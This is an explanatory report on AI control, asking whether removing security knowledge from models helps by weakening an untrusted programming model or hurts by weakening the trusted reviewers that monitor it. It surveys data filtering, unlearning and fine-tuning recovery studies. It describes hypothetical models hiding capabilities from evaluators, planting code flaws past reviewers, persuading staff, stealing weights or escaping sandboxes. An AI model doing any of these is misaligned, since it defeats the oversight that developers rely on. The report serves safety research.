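# Does removing security knowledge from AI models make AI control stronger or weaker?

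## What is AI control, and why would anyone remove security knowledge from a model?

AI control is a branch of AI safety that develops measures to keep an AI model from causing serious harm even if the model tries to. In most other safety work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, developers train a model to behave well or put up barriers against people who want to misuse it. Researchers in AI control allow for the possibility that the training failed without anyone noticing, so that the model itself is the adversary. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says the field seeks measures that are "robust to intentional subversion" and notes that safeguards against misuse don't have this purpose. According to UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, the worry arises because current methods of alignment, which means getting a model's goals and actions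 to match what people intend, come with no guarantee.

One proposal for strengthening control is to remove security knowledge from the model. Security knowledge here means facts and skills about how people attack and defend computer systems. A model that has never learned how attackers get into a server should have a harder time getting into one. But this knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves both harmful and legitimate purposes. The people and models that check an AI's work for sabotage need much of the same knowledge to recognise an attack. Removing it could therefore weaken both the ability to attack and the ability to detect attacks, and it isn't obvious in advance which would weaken more.

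### One model writes, others check

Companies that build AI models now routinely use their best ones as programmers. According to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international report on research priorities in AI safety, developers first use their most capable models internally, without outside oversight, and by 2026 they were using them across the whole organisation, including to build new models and automate safety checks.

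The model receives a task, writes code and runs it in a sandbox, a restricted environment that the model must not leave. The sandbox might have no internet connection or give access to only a few of the company's files. When the code is ready, a second model reads it and flags anything that looks harmful. A human engineer reviews the code and the flags and decides whether to add the change to the company's software.

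The programmer in this picture is an untrusted model. It is capable enough to do harm, and its developer does not assume that it has good intentions, though it may be well behaved. The second model is a trusted model, which its developer is confident will not deliberately cause harm, often because it is less capable. Here it serves as a monitor, the general name for a model or program that reads another model's actions or output and flags what looks harmful.

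If the trusted model is trusted because it is weaker, then that arrangement has a weaker model checking a stronger model's work. Singapore AISI lists the monitoring of smarter untrusted systems, by humans together with weaker and relatively trusted systems, among the problems that still need research, and adds that nobody has verified the overseers' alignment either. Some review arrangements use a strong reviewer instead. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes controls around AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools), including an AI code reviewer as capable as a frontier model (one of the most advanced models). That reviewer checks each change for errors, security vulnerabilities and any mismatch with the change's stated purpose. A human reviewer then acts on its output, which adds a second check, but what the human pays attention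 to depends partly on what the AI reviewer has pointed out.

UK AISI concentrates on preventing four kinds of harm inside an AI company: a model might steal model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), steal secrets such as credentials, set up unauthorised copies of itself, or sabotage safety research. The institute also plans to test whether AI systems can plant vulnerabilities in a developer's code without human reviewers noticing. Security knowledge plausibly helps a model do several of these things, but it helps less with sabotaging an experiment, where knowing how the research works may matter more than knowing how to attack a server.

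### Two ways to argue that a model is safe

A developer who wants to use the untrusted model needs a reason to think that doing so is safe. Safety researchers call a structured version of that reasoning a safety case, a term they borrowed from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that writing the reasoning down lets people see how the overall verdict changes when a piece of the evidence changes, for example when a safeguard stops working. That is useful here because removing security knowledge may change two pieces of the evidence at once.

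*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments into types, two of which matter here. An inability argument is that the model could not do the harmful thing in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. A control argument is that the model could not do it given the measures around it. For the company's programmer, the inability argument would be that the model could not break into anything important even if left alone with an open internet connection. The control argument would be that it might be able to, but the sandbox would contain the attempt or the reviewers would catch it.

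Both arguments need evidence about what the model can do at its best. A red team, a group of people who play the attacker, first lists the strategies that could lead to harm. The team then designs safe stand-in tasks that the model would have to master before it could carry out those strategies, and checks that the model fails them. Failure alone is weak evidence, because the model may have been given a clumsy prompt or may be hiding what it can do. The testers therefore try hard to draw out the model's full ability through tools, better prompts or extra training on worked examples, a process called elicitation. Finally, the developer has to argue that the red team was about as inventive as the model would be, which Clymer and colleagues concede is hard to justify.

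For a control argument, the red team also attacks the protective measures. UK AISI sketched what such an argument would need in order to show that a model inside an AI company won't leak sensitive data. The red team must have elicited the model's real ability to get data out, the control measures must work at least as well in actual use as in the test, and the developer must extrapolate cautiously from the test to actual use.

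Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on inability arguments first and control arguments later. They thought inability arguments could be very strong when a model falls far short of the dangerous ability, but rated them poorly on whether they would still work as AI advances, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would likely have some dangerous abilities.

Removing security knowledge is an attempt to keep a model incapable in one area even as its general abilities improve. Clymer and colleagues still classify it under control arguments, which makes sense because the removal is meant to make the model less able to get past the particular sandbox and reviewers around it. Nobody expects it to make a strong programming model harmless everywhere.

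### The case for removal

The simplest case for removing knowledge from a model concerns human misuse. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* argues that if a language model has memorised facts that would help someone build a biological weapon, deleting those facts removes that particular worry. The control version of the argument treats the model itself as the malicious user.

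An early form of the idea appeared in a short internet forum post, soon after a surge in public interest in AI risk. Its author, who had a background in cybersecurity, proposed that developers leave material on cybersecurity and dangerous biology out of the training data for their most advanced models. The cybersecurity material included records of specific vulnerabilities, whole classes of vulnerability, attack techniques, operating system protections against them, and security tools. The author thought that a small language model could identify such texts, and that the filter wouldn't have to be perfect because models needed so much data to learn anything that a little leftover material would teach them little.

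The post also made a social argument. Most legitimate users never need this material, and it is so narrow that removing it would hardly make a model worse at anything else. Security testers, scientists and armed forces, who do need it, could train their own specialised models. The post therefore already suggested that different models might hold different knowledge, but only to accommodate specialist users. It did not mention reviewers.

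The author wrote that filtering would not solve alignment and would do little against a superintelligence, but would gain time. A model without the knowledge would have to look it up, which takes an agent that can search and learn as it works, or invent it from nothing. The author expected both abilities to arrive only after models had become dangerous for other reasons. For the ability to look things up, that expectation has not held up well. By 2026, Singapore AISI was describing agents as rapidly becoming more powerful and more common, and an agent with a web browser can look up a good deal. The argument for removal now depends more on the sandbox, because a model that lacks a fact and has no connection to the outside world can't look it up.

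Clymer and colleagues endorsed the idea more cautiously. Developers could filter the facts out of the training data or use unlearning, which changes a model after training so that it no longer shows the chosen knowledge, then keep checking that the model had not picked the facts up again. This is attractive because some attacks depend on particular facts, however clever the attacker is. A cyberattack may be impossible for someone who doesn't know certain things about the target server's operating system. For that reason, they rated knowledge removal strong on keeping up with progress, a criterion on which they rated inability arguments weak.

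Clymer and colleagues were less impressed by the amount of safety that removing knowledge could provide at any one time. Many ways around control measures require no special facts. For example, a model might persuade a member of staff to help it. Persuasion relies on such general skills that removing them could damage the model's reasoning as a whole. The researchers concluded that developers would have to combine knowledge removal with other arguments, which for the company means arguments based on the sandbox and the reviewers. This is difficult because removing knowledge may change the reviewers too.

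### The case against it

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* (December 2025) states the objection to removal, which is that defensive and offensive work in cybersecurity "often rely on the same underlying knowledge and techniques". Security Boulevard's *As Capabilities Advance Quickly OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risk* (2025) reported on the post and on OpenAI's warning that its coming models might produce working attacks on even well-defended systems. That risk gave OpenAI an obvious reason to consider removing security knowledge. According to the trade publication SC Media, OpenAI decided against restricting what its models know and chose a combination of training, monitoring and red teaming.

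That decision is weaker evidence about control than it may seem, because OpenAI was weighing misuse by customers against help for defenders, whom it described as often outnumbered and short of resources. It was also building products to help those defenders audit code and fix vulnerabilities, so it had a commercial reason to keep the knowledge in. But the sentence about shared knowledge applies directly to the company in the example, where the trusted model's job is to audit code for vulnerabilities. If its developer trained it on the same filtered data as the untrusted model, it may miss a planted flaw because it never learned what one looks like.

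Human reviewers keep their own security knowledge even if it is removed from the models, which reduces the problem somewhat, though it is hard to know by how much. UK AISI notes that earlier research used language models in place of human auditors, and calls for studies of real auditors, including how their existing skills affect the result. If the humans mostly act on what the AI reviewer flags, they may never examine the flaw it missed, even if they have the expertise to recognize it.

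A critic who replied to the forum post raised a different problem. The critic pointed out that a model that knows nothing about security will write insecure code, and attackers will find the holes if nobody with security training reviews that code before it goes on the internet. At best the model would warn its users that it lacks this knowledge, and users in a hurry would ignore the warning. An untrusted model with no bad intentions could therefore still leave openings in the company's own systems.

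The post's author replied that writing safe code and attacking systems require quite different knowledge. A programmer has to know the common mistakes and how to avoid them, so the author would keep that material in the training data, at least for models that write code. But a programmer does not need to know the techniques attackers use once they have found a mistake. The dispute is mainly about whether a filter can separate these two kinds of knowledge. If it can, a developer can remove what an attacker needs and keep most of what a reviewer needs. If the two are entangled, weakening the attacker also weakens the reviewer. The forum exchange did not settle this, though the author suggested a sensible test, measuring filtered models on existing benchmarks for secure code. UK AISI still wants researchers to develop methods that remove a narrow harmful ability without degrading others.

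### Putting two rates together

A little arithmetic shows why the answer can go either way. Suppose the untrusted model tries to plant a flaw in the company's software. For harm to follow, the attempt has to succeed technically and the review has to miss it. Write *s* for the probability that an attempt succeeds and *m* for the probability that review misses it. Assume also that the two are independent, so that knowing whether an attempt works tells you nothing about whether the reviewers will overlook it. Then the probability that an attempt ends in harm is

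*P*(harm) = *s* × *m*

The numbers in the table are invented, and only their pattern matters.

| Which models lose the knowledge | Attempt succeeds (*s*) | Review misses it (*m*) | Harm gets through (*s* × *m*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Both | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Only the untrusted model | 30% | 20% | 6% |

Filtering both models lowers the untrusted model's success rate from 50% to 30%, as supporters of removal hoped, but control still gets worse. Out of a thousand attempts, 120 now end in harm, up from 100, because the reviewers miss attacks twice as often. Filtering only the untrusted model reduces the number to 60. That option can't backfire in this simple model, since *s* falls and *m* stays the same. But it requires the developer to maintain two models with different knowledge, and the formula leaves out any flaws that the filtered untrusted model introduces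 by accident.

The general condition follows from the formula. Removing the knowledge from both models helps only if the product of the two rates falls:

*s*(after) × *m*(after) < *s*(before) × *m*(before)

With success down to 30%, removal helps only if the miss rate stays below 10 ÷ 30, or about 33%. Because proportional changes are what matter, a small increase in the miss rate can cancel the benefit when review is already good. Suppose review misses only 2% of attempts, and removal again cuts the success rate from 50% to 30%. The benefit is gone once the miss rate reaches 3.3%, an increase of little more than one percentage point, which a small test might not detect.

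The product also undervalues review because it leaves out what the developer learns from a caught attempt. When reviewers catch an attempt, the developer has reason to suspect everything else the model has written, but an attempt that fails unnoticed gives no such warning. In the invented figures, the share of attempts that reviewers catch falls from 80% to 60% when both models lose the knowledge.

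Singapore AISI lists estimating how well several safeguards work together as a research problem. The assumption most likely to fail is that the safeguards are independent, because the attempts that work best may also be the hardest to notice. If reviewers miss 20% of all attempts but 30% of those that would succeed, the first row of the table should be 15% instead of 10%. Removing security knowledge could also make the table's figure too high. A model without that knowledge may turn to methods that never needed it, such as persuading a colleague, and a reviewer without it may be no worse at noticing those methods. The relevant measurement is therefore how often reviewers miss attempts that would have succeeded, both with and without the security knowledge.

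## How is knowledge removed from a model, and does it stay removed?

The arithmetic above assumes that removing security knowledge lowers an untrusted model's chance of success. This requires the knowledge to be gone and to stay gone while the model is in use. How well developers can do this depends a good deal on when they intervene.

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first phase of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program calculates the loss, a number that measures how far off they were. It then slightly adjusts the model's millions or billions of weights, also called parameters, to reduce the loss. No single weight holds a single fact. The adjustments from a virology textbook are mixed with those from cookery blogs and court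 rulings, so nobody can simply find the virology in the finished model and delete it.

Developers can keep text on a subject out of a model's training data, steer what the model learns from that text into a part of the network that they plan to delete, or train the finished model to stop showing what it knows. Researchers have tested all three methods, mostly on biology and medicine.

### Leaving out whole documents

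The simplest form of data filtering is to remove unwanted documents from the training text and train a new model on the rest. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They were concerned about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, and tried to keep out a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons.

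Reading hundreds of millions of documents closely would take too much computation, so the researchers built a filter with two stages, a quick keyword search and a more careful check. To get the keywords, they had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the unwanted subject. A program then searched every training document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of those in the main phase of training, went straight into the training data.

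The second, more careful stage checked the flagged documents. A document can mention pathogens and still be harmless, so the researchers trained a small language model on about 198,000 labelled examples to tell harmful documents from harmless ones. The model scored each flagged document, and the researchers removed those above a set threshold. Running this stage took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the main model.

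The researchers compared a strict and a looser version of the filter. The strict version skipped the careful stage and removed every document the word search had flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase that contained more specialist text. The looser version treated the main phase in the same way but used both stages in the final phase, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

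Both versions were designed to remove too much rather than too little. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was unwanted, so more than half of the discarded text was harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues checked what the models had failed to learn with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats. Someone who always picks the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also prepared a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options together and the testers check which one the model gives the highest probability.

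On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, though some models that had received a safeguard after training scored lower still. The researchers found no overall loss of ability outside biology when they tested common sense, reading comprehension and 53 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark. But they warn that discarding so much text could have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

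Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a similar experiment in the same month with a much smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, had a classifier score each training document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They then trained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the researchers describe this as a 33% reduction:

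(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

The filtered model got about three fewer questions right in every hundred than the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model already scored close to chance, so it had little knowledge to remove, and the experiment is a weak test of what filtering could do to a model that knows a lot. At the same filter setting, scores did not drop significantly on any of the tests of harmless subjects, including natural science and code.

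One of their results suggests that it is risky to judge a filter without training a model on its output. The classifier that sorted test documents best was a large model following written instructions. But when the researchers added it to the filter as a second check, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained without any filter. They suspect that their test documents, which other language models had written, were too different from real training text.

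### Leaving out single tokens

Dangerous information often appears in otherwise useful documents, so a filter that works on whole documents must either discard the useful part or keep the dangerous part. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) avoided this choice by filtering individual tokens. Their models were too small to show any truly dangerous ability, so they used medicine as the unwanted subject and tried to preserve biology.

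Labelling medical tokens by hand would have been slow, so the researchers first collected examples by applying a sparse autoencoder to an existing language model. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of the roughly 600 features that responded to medicine. Tokens next to it also counted if they activated at least one, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" would be marked, not just "catheter".

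These labels were used to train a classifier small enough to run on all the training text. During pretraining, the model was not trained to predict the tokens the classifier had marked. In one version, the model could still read those tokens as context for the words around them. In a stricter version, a blank placeholder replaced them, so the model never saw them.

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens from the training data did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology than filtering whole documents. The largest token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and their answers to ordinary health questions were often nonsense, such as that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Their scores fell slightly in biology but not in other subjects.

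The effect also grew with the size of the model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the strictest token filter left a model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about a 30th. These figures are easy to misread because they compare each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters, but in absolute terms its larger models were still better at the removed subjects than its smaller ones. The absolute level is what matters for AI control, because a model that is weak for its size may still be capable of escaping a sandbox.

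Rathi and Radford found that the filtered models' internal activity could be used to distinguish medical from non-medical text almost as well as an unfiltered model's. It was much less useful for telling a passage on neurology from one on infectious disease. If security knowledge behaves the same way, a filtered reviewer might recognise that code relates to security but be unable to tell what is wrong with it.

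### Confining knowledge to parameters and deleting them

Filters miss some documents, and the model learns as much from those as from any others. Shilov and colleagues designed a method called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) to reduce the effect of such mistakes. It trains the model on every document but reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. In their main experiment, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on the English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads, which relate the words in a passage to one another, and 64 of the 4,096 units that process the result.

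A classifier sorts the text into three groups, and the training program handles each differently:

| Training text | Parameters that make the prediction | Parameters that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as something else | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Not labelled | All | All |

The first row pushes biology knowledge into the reserved parameters. The second trains the rest of the network to work without them. At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. A developer who keeps a copy from just before that step has two versions of the model from one training run.

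Most of the effect of unlabelled biology text (the third row) went to the reserved parameters, even though that text could adjust the whole network. Once those parameters have begun to specialise in biology, the network mostly uses them to process any biology text, labelled or not, so training adjusts them the most.

Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of missing labels in a smaller experiment, in which they tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in Spanish and English. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network, whereas a filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data.

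On Wikipedia, SGTM removed more biology knowledge than filtering did at any given level of general ability. The SGTM model was worse at biology than a model trained without the biology articles. It was also worse than one trained without the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well, presumably because biology also appears in many other articles. SGTM needed 5% to 6% more computing power to reach the same general ability. The models were very small by current standards, and the researchers measured only how well they predicted text, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a large model could do after the same treatment.

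### Unlearning after training

The methods described so far all require training a new model. Unlearning starts from a finished one, which makes it far cheaper, and for several years it was the obvious method to try. A well-known example from 2024 is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Rathi and Radford used it as their point of comparison, as did Shilov and colleagues.

To apply RMU, a developer collects some text on the unwanted subject and some ordinary text, and runs both through the model. The developer then trains the model further to change its activations, the intermediate numbers that one layer passes to the next. The training aims to push the activations for the unwanted subject towards a random pattern that carries no information, and to keep those for ordinary text unchanged. After enough training, a question about the unwanted subject produces noise partway through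 the network, so the later layers receive no useful information.

This process can make a model look extremely ignorant. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the RMU models predicted medical text worse than the filtered models, which had never learned any medicine. But with a little further training on medical text, the RMU models recovered quickly, while the filtered models improved only gradually. This suggests that RMU had suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

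*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj et al., 2026), a survey of the field up to mid-2026, distinguishes three depths of removal. A model may merely stop giving the answer, its internal traces of the knowledge may become weaker, or it may become equivalent to a model that never saw the material. Only the third counts as true forgetting, and none of the methods reviewed achieved it. Shankar and colleagues think two kinds of knowledge require true forgetting, and one of them is hazardous knowledge, which includes techniques for attacking computers.

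They start by explaining that one common unlearning technique, which rewards the model for getting the unwanted text wrong, adds new adjustments on top of the original training rather than reversing it. These adjustments change the model's output but leave much of the underlying structure in place, so further training only has to undo small, recent changes. More precise techniques try to edit just the parameters that hold the knowledge, but they assume that the knowledge sits in an identifiable place, which is only roughly true in a large model.

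### How much further training brings the knowledge back

Researchers usually test the depth of removal by training the model on the missing subject and seeing how quickly it catches up with an unfiltered model. Further training of this kind is called fine-tuning. Shilov and colleagues ran the test on their Wikipedia models, with these results:

| How biology was removed | Fine-tuning steps to full recovery | Biology tokens needed |
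|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

RMU was reversed about seven times sooner than the other methods. Rathi and Radford's results were more mixed. In their 1.8-billion-parameter models, reversing RMU took 13 times fewer tokens than reversing their strictest token filter, but only 1.5 times fewer than reversing document filtering. Filtering's advantage over unlearning clearly depends on how thorough the filter is.

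In the hardest test of this kind, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their 6.9-billion-parameter models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards that can be added after training.

Even fine-tuning on unrelated text weakened those other safeguards. The researchers trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, as a company might when adapting a model to its own needs. The hazardous knowledge soon returned in models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text much as RMU does. It did not return in the filtered models, as one would expect if they had nothing to recover.

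O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that 10,000 steps is not many. Anyone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps could run several thousand more at little extra cost. They thought good training text would be harder to get, since the harmless research collection they used was part of a project that cost more than $200,000.

In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, which tested filtering in models that read protein sequences instead of words and estimated what it would take to recover the removed knowledge. They removed all viral proteins from the training data and trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. The filtering worked, and it worked better in the larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered models became much better at predicting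 the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The filtered models made only 36% of that improvement, but 99% of the corresponding improvement for other proteins.

Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single high-end AI chip and cost $47 to $79. Maiwald and colleagues also estimated that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text. That estimate assumes 10,000 steps of fine-tuning are enough for recovery, but *Deep Ignorance* reported that its models resisted that many, so the real cost may be higher, though it would still be small for anyone with a serious purpose.

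The two newer studies have conflicting results on whether removal lasts longer in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, relative to their original training, to relearn what was removed. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more, both in absolute terms and relative to their original training. This may be partly because Rathi and Radford trained their larger models on more text, while Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount. Both studies used models much smaller than those companies now use as programmers.

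Recovery through fine-tuning matters less for AI control than for open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune. An AI company keeps its models' parameters private. An untrusted model would need both the training text and control of a training run to retrain itself on the missing subject, and if it could get those, the control measures would already have failed. Slow recovery is useful to the company mainly as evidence. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model that stays ignorant under determined fine-tuning probably lacks the knowledge and isn't hiding it, which the company must show to make an inability argument.

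The company could also restore the knowledge by accident, by training the model further on material the filter allowed. Developers keep training their models long after pretraining, and a programming model will train on a lot of code. Maiwald and colleagues gave a filtered model extra training on mutations in non-viral proteins only, which the filter had always allowed. Its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, where 1 is perfect, closing 63% of the gap to the score the unfiltered model had before any extra training. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

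This seems to conflict with the Wikipedia test, in which unrelated text restored nothing. A likely explanation is that proteins from other organisms have much more in common with viral proteins than encyclopaedia articles have with specialist virology. Ordinary programming is similarly close to computer security, so a developer who filters security text out of pretraining has good reason to test the model again after each later round of training, as Clymer and colleagues recommended.

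### Information the model can look up

The main weakness of filtering is that a model can still use the removed information if it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues demonstrated this with 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. Their filtered models did badly when they had to answer from memory, but both they and the unfiltered model did well when the relevant summary was in the prompt. SGTM probably has the same weakness, since Shilov and colleagues expect it to behave like filtering in this respect. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that large models could learn a removed subject from just a few examples found by a search tool.

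Circuit breaking did better here because it disrupts the processing of harmful text whatever its source. Models with this protection often failed to answer even when given the summary. Filtering and circuit breaking together resisted several kinds of attack better than either did alone. But every defence tested failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the summaries.

The researchers add that the weakness may not matter much for misuse by people. If the information is easy to find with a search tool, a malicious person could search for it directly and would gain little from the model. This reasoning doesn't apply to AI control, because the untrusted model can use a search tool to get back the information that the filter removed. Even in a sandbox with no internet connection, a programming model needs manuals, source code and records of past bugs to do its job, and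 some of those will contain security information.

The experiment may also understate how well removal works. The researchers designed the questions to be trivial for anyone who had the summary, so a model only had to find the right sentence. Attacking a computer system usually takes many steps and may call for judgement that a manual doesn't supply. A filtered model that can copy an answer from a page might still struggle to use a whole manual to carry out a long task.

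### From biology to computer security

Filtering has not worked for everything developers want to remove. Other researchers found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for hazardous biology because it consists of precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, and a model that misses those documents has no other way to learn them. On their account, a model needs no special facts to be rude or go along with a harmful request, and it can pick up these tendencies from almost any text.

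Computer security seems to fall somewhere in between. Filtering handles precise facts well, such as the details of a particular flaw in a particular program. It is less clear whether filtering can remove the ability to read code and notice what could go wrong, because a model may learn much of that from ordinary programming text. Results from biology may therefore overstate how well filtering would work for security.

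Roland and colleagues provide a little direct evidence. They trained models with 800 million parameters from scratch on web pages, code and general research papers, with or without extra text in four specialist subjects. One subject was computer security and related fields such as networking and operating systems. They used the filtered models mainly as a baseline for a method related to SGTM that gives each subject its own removable module. Filtering the specialist text made the models worse at predicting text in the missing subjects and hardly affected their general performance. As in the biology studies, the effect of filtering survived fine-tuning far better than the effect of unlearning did.

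The researchers averaged these results over four subjects (security, virology, nuclear physics and a rare programming language), so the results for security alone might have been better or worse. They measured how well the models predicted research papers, not whether the models could find or exploit a flaw. The specialist security papers made up only 0.25% of the training text. Because the researchers sorted the text by source, any security material in the web pages and code stayed in every model's training data. A developer who wanted to remove security knowledge thoroughly would have to find that material too.

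Another of their experiments shows how much filtering depends on finding the unwanted material. The researchers withheld half of the labels from their training text, so that a filter would miss about half of the unwanted material. The filtered model was then as good at the subjects it was meant to lack as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training. The version with removable modules was only as good as an ordinary model 60% of the way through, because the modules absorbed much of the unlabelled text. Even so, Roland and colleagues warn that no method may be able to cleanly separate an unwanted ability from a wanted one when the two overlap heavily.

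## Can security skill be separated from general programming skill?

Computer security and programming skills overlap, but the evidence conflicts on how much. Some unlearning methods now suppress hazardous security knowledge in multiple-choice tests while leaving harmless computing knowledge almost untouched. But in practical tests, models have become good at attacking computers apparently because they became better at programming in general, which suggests that removing their attack skill would also remove much of their programming skill.

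### Hazardous and harmless questions

Most of the unlearning evidence relies on WMDP-Cyber, the computer-security counterpart of the biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) bases the cyber questions on four stages of an attack: gathering information about a target, finding a weakness and preparing a way to exploit it, launching the attack, and keeping control of the machine afterwards. It concentrates on the second stage, which is often the hardest. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on a later unlearning method, counts 1,987 questions in the set.

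Li, Pan and colleagues deliberately chose questions about moderately dangerous skills, such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). They wanted models to keep general security knowledge, such as the fact that ransomware is a type of malware, and they did not want to publish anything about attacking a power grid. They expected that a model without the moderately dangerous skills would also lack the most dangerous ones. They mostly left out defensive knowledge because removing it could hinder legitimate work.

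Researchers use the exam-style benchmark MMLU to check whether unlearning has also removed knowledge it should have left intact. Two MMLU subjects, college computer science and computer security, are close to WMDP-Cyber. If an unlearning method removed all the knowledge that WMDP-Cyber tests and nothing else, a model's WMDP-Cyber score would fall to 25%, the score expected from guessing, and its scores on both MMLU subjects would not change.

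The first attempt fell well short of that. Li, Pan and colleagues used CUT, a method that alters a model's activations on hazardous text much as RMU does. On Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, CUT lowered the WMDP-Cyber score from 42.9% to 24.9% and the overall MMLU score only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The college computer science score changed little, but the computer-security score dropped sharply.

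One reason was the text used to preserve the model's other knowledge. The researchers had collected harmless computing documents for this purpose, but CUT worked better with general Wikipedia text, because training on closely related material tended to reteach the unwanted knowledge. The method therefore had no examples of the security knowledge it was supposed to preserve.

This kind of damage barely changes the overall MMLU score. Computer security accounts for 100 of roughly 14,000 questions, so a 20-percentage-point drop there lowers the overall score by about 0.14 points. A study that reports only the overall score can't show whether a model would still be useful as a security reviewer.

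### Two methods with little reported damage

*AGTAO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this damage during unlearning. At each step, the method calculates one gradient for forgetting the hazardous text and another for remembering the harmless text. Each gradient is a direction in which to move the model's weights. When the two directions conflict, the method applies a penalty that steers training away from the conflict. It also looks for small changes to the model's activations that would revive the forgotten knowledge, then trains the model to resist them.

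They compared the method with several others on Zephyr-7B. The table shows a selection of their results, in per cent:

| Method | WMDP-Cyber (hazardous) | MMLU computer security | MMLU college computer science | MMLU overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.0 | 65 | 50 | 58.1 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 43.2 | 65 | 47 | 57.2 |
| Projected-gradient unlearning | 32.5 | 62 | 50 | 57.8 |
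| RMU | 28.2 | 45 | 49 | 57.1 |
| AGTAO | 25.3 | 68 | 51 | 58.3 |

The older methods show the expected trade-off. Negative preference optimisation preserved the computer-security score but removed almost none of the hazardous knowledge, while RMU removed most of it and lowered the score by 20 points. AGTAO removed more than RMU with no measurable loss. Its three-point gain in computer security amounts to three questions and could easily be chance, but the 23-point gap between AGTAO and RMU is too large to dismiss.

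This is the best evidence so far that security knowledge can be separated from general programming knowledge. But it comes from one small model, and Li, Zhang and colleagues used invented author biographies, not security material, to test whether the forgetting lasted through retraining.

Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, instead changed how a model interprets a request, using a method called LIRA. They trained a classifier to detect from the model's internal activity whether a question called for hazardous knowledge. They then adjusted the model until the classifier could no longer tell, and repeated the process with a newly trained classifier. As a result, the later layers, which produce the answer, receive little sign that the question was about hacking.

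Removing security knowledge is meant to raise the model's loss on hazardous answers. Harmless knowledge was measured by the model's loss on written answers to ordinary computing questions, where an increase would mean that the model had got worse.

| Model | Method | WMDP-Cyber accuracy (points) | Loss on hazardous answers | Loss on harmless answers | MMLU overall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
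| Gemma 2 9B | LIRA | −21.2 | +5.4 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | RMU | −24.0 | +1.7 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
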